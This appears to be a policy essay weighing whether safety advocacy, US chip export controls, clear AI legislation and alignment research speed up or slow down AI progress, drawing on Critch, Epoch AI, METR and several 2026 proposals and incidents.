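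If OpenAI raised the pace of AI progress by 10 percent, and a similar company would otherwise have appeared three years later, the g × L formula gives an acceleration of about 110 days, close to Habryka's highest estimate for the release of ChatGPT. Safety warnings would account for only part of this acceleration, since OpenAI's founders had other motives. But even a third of it would be more than most estimates of the acceleration from a technical safety method.

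Hendrycks and Woodside think the chance of attracting investment is a poor reason to give up on safety or to let only a select few know about it. They think so much caution would be self-defeating, since governments will not limit a danger that nobody is allowed to mention.

This is a good argument against silence, but advocates can still choose their audience. Telling investors how powerful AI will soon be is more likely to lead to a new company than testifying to lawmakers about a failed safety test. The danger was also greater when the field was small. In 2010, one introduction could significantly affect an AI company's funding. After Anthropic's record share sale, investors are unlikely to learn much from another warning, while voters and lawmakers would probably learn more.

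### Export controls and Chinese chips

The United States has limited sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, partly to slow Chinese AI. These controls could speed it up in the long run, because Chinese developers that can't buy from Nvidia have to look for domestic suppliers, whose extra sales pay for better chips.

There is some evidence of substitution. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports DeepSeek's statement that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. This means the chips are good enough to run a finished model for real customers. It doesn't show that they are as good for training a new one, which requires thousands of chips to work closely together for weeks.

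Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) suggests that quantity is a bigger problem. It estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. Huawei's site would need almost four years to catch up if it doubled its capacity every year and Colossus 2 stayed the same. A comparison of two sites is only a rough guide to the gap between the countries.

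The two findings are compatible, because controls can help Huawei while leaving China with less computing power. Suppose China would have imported 100 units and made 10 without the controls, but with them it smuggles in 10 and makes 20. The controls have doubled domestic production, but the total has fallen from 110 to 30. They would increase the total only if domestic production rose above 100.

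The controls probably also explain only part of Huawei's progress, since the company announced its first Ascend chips in 2018 and the Chinese government already wanted a domestic chip industry. Smuggling makes the effect even harder to measure. Hashim and colleagues report that members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December 2026 about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it. Such diversion weakens the controls, but it also reduces Chinese companies' need for domestic substitutes.

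On current evidence, export controls still slow Chinese AI more than they speed it up. That could change if Huawei solves its production problems. The United States would then also lose some influence over China's AI, because it could no longer threaten to withhold chips that China needed.

A limit on American companies might slow China in another way. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. This effect would shrink as Chinese developers relied more on their own research.

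### Do clear rules speed up adoption?

A company may hesitate to build or buy an AI system if it doesn't know what the law will require. A clear law could remove that doubt and bring in revenue sooner, even if lawmakers only wanted to make AI safer.

Politicians often assume that clear rules encourage innovation. Congressman Scott Franklin calls for such rules in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from Representative Jay Obernolte's office. Two sponsors of the same bill make a similar case in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, however, the Trump administration has concentrated on removing rules it considers obstacles to innovation. These political positions are not evidence about what companies do.

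The export restrictions that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026 are a more concrete case. LawAI criticizes the government's response as improvised and heavy-handed, carried out under powers not designed for frontier AI and without due process for the company. A law with a settled procedure might have prevented or shortened the interruption. The case shows that unclear law can stop sales for a while, but it doesn't show that uncertainty was keeping many customers away beforehand.

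Research on the GDPR, Europe's privacy law, suggests the opposite. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that the law caused about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear and that the number of new apps then fell by half. Small app developers are very different from OpenAI or Google, which can afford lawyers, and the GDPR is not especially clear. Still, the study suggests that the cost of complying with a rule can outweigh the benefit of knowing what the rule is.

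The SAFE AI Act would also leave considerable uncertainty. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy says the bill gives companies "clear rules", but Jacobs calls it a floor on which states can build stronger protections. A company might therefore have to follow different rules in different states. Any boost to adoption would probably be smaller than under a single national standard, and the limits on capability growth would counteract this boost.

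### Making governance demands feasible

Technical researchers can affect what lawmakers are willing to require. Critch distinguishes consumer demand from governance demand, which is social and political pressure for AI to have or avoid certain effects on society. A company that meets a governance demand proves that doing so is possible, even if its competitors say otherwise. Critch's example is Twitter's civic integrity policy, which he sees partly as a response to pressure from the company's own employees.

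Researchers can provide similar proof by publishing solutions in advance. Critch insists that they must not exaggerate how complete those solutions are, because exaggeration would give people less reason to believe later claims that a demand is feasible.

Recent regulatory proposals give this argument practical support. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published six months before the SAFE AI Act's text, objects that another proposed federal framework relies on measurements that don't exist. There was no agreed way to evaluate whether AI could improve itself, escape human control or help with cyberattacks and weapons. The framework left the methods to be developed later by CAISI and the companies whose models CAISI would measure.

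A limit on capability growth has the same difficulty, since CAISI can't enforce it without a way to measure that growth. METR's time horizon is an obvious candidate, but METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, though companies could still improve their models through better methods. Larsen and Dean's audits are a good example of the work Critch recommends, and they would do little to help anyone build a better model. A new measure of general capability carries more risk, because developers could use it as a target.

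Lifland and colleagues report that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. Anthropic's 14-day wait is also a demonstration in Critch's sense. If the company can wait without serious harm to its business, its competitors will find it harder to claim that a legally required wait is impossible. It would not prove that they could wait the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes without such harm.

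### Alignment and the time left for treaties

Critch expects developers to come under strong pressure to sell powerful AI systems once they can align them with individual users, and thinks society could then change too fast for people to understand or control. Critch therefore claims that progress in alignment leaves less time for treaties.

Suppose a treaty will take 60 months to negotiate, and companies are on track to release the AI systems it covers in 62 months. If alignment research brings the release forward by three months, the treaty comes a month too late. Those three months would make no difference if the treaty needed ten years or were already in force.

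Poor alignment kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, which supports the first step of Critch's argument. But OpenAI released a successor within a month or two of the planned date, and major treaties usually take years. Alignment research is therefore likely to decide the outcome only when a treaty is nearly ready.

The time it takes to reach a treaty can also change. Jacobs and Beyer cite recent AI incidents as a reason for Congress to act, so better alignment could make such incidents rarer and slow governments down. That would strengthen Critch's claim, but it is a weak reason to hold back alignment research, because the same failures could become catastrophic before any treaty is signed. Researchers who share Critch's worry could instead work on ways for countries to check each other's compliance, which would shorten negotiations without making AI easier to sell.
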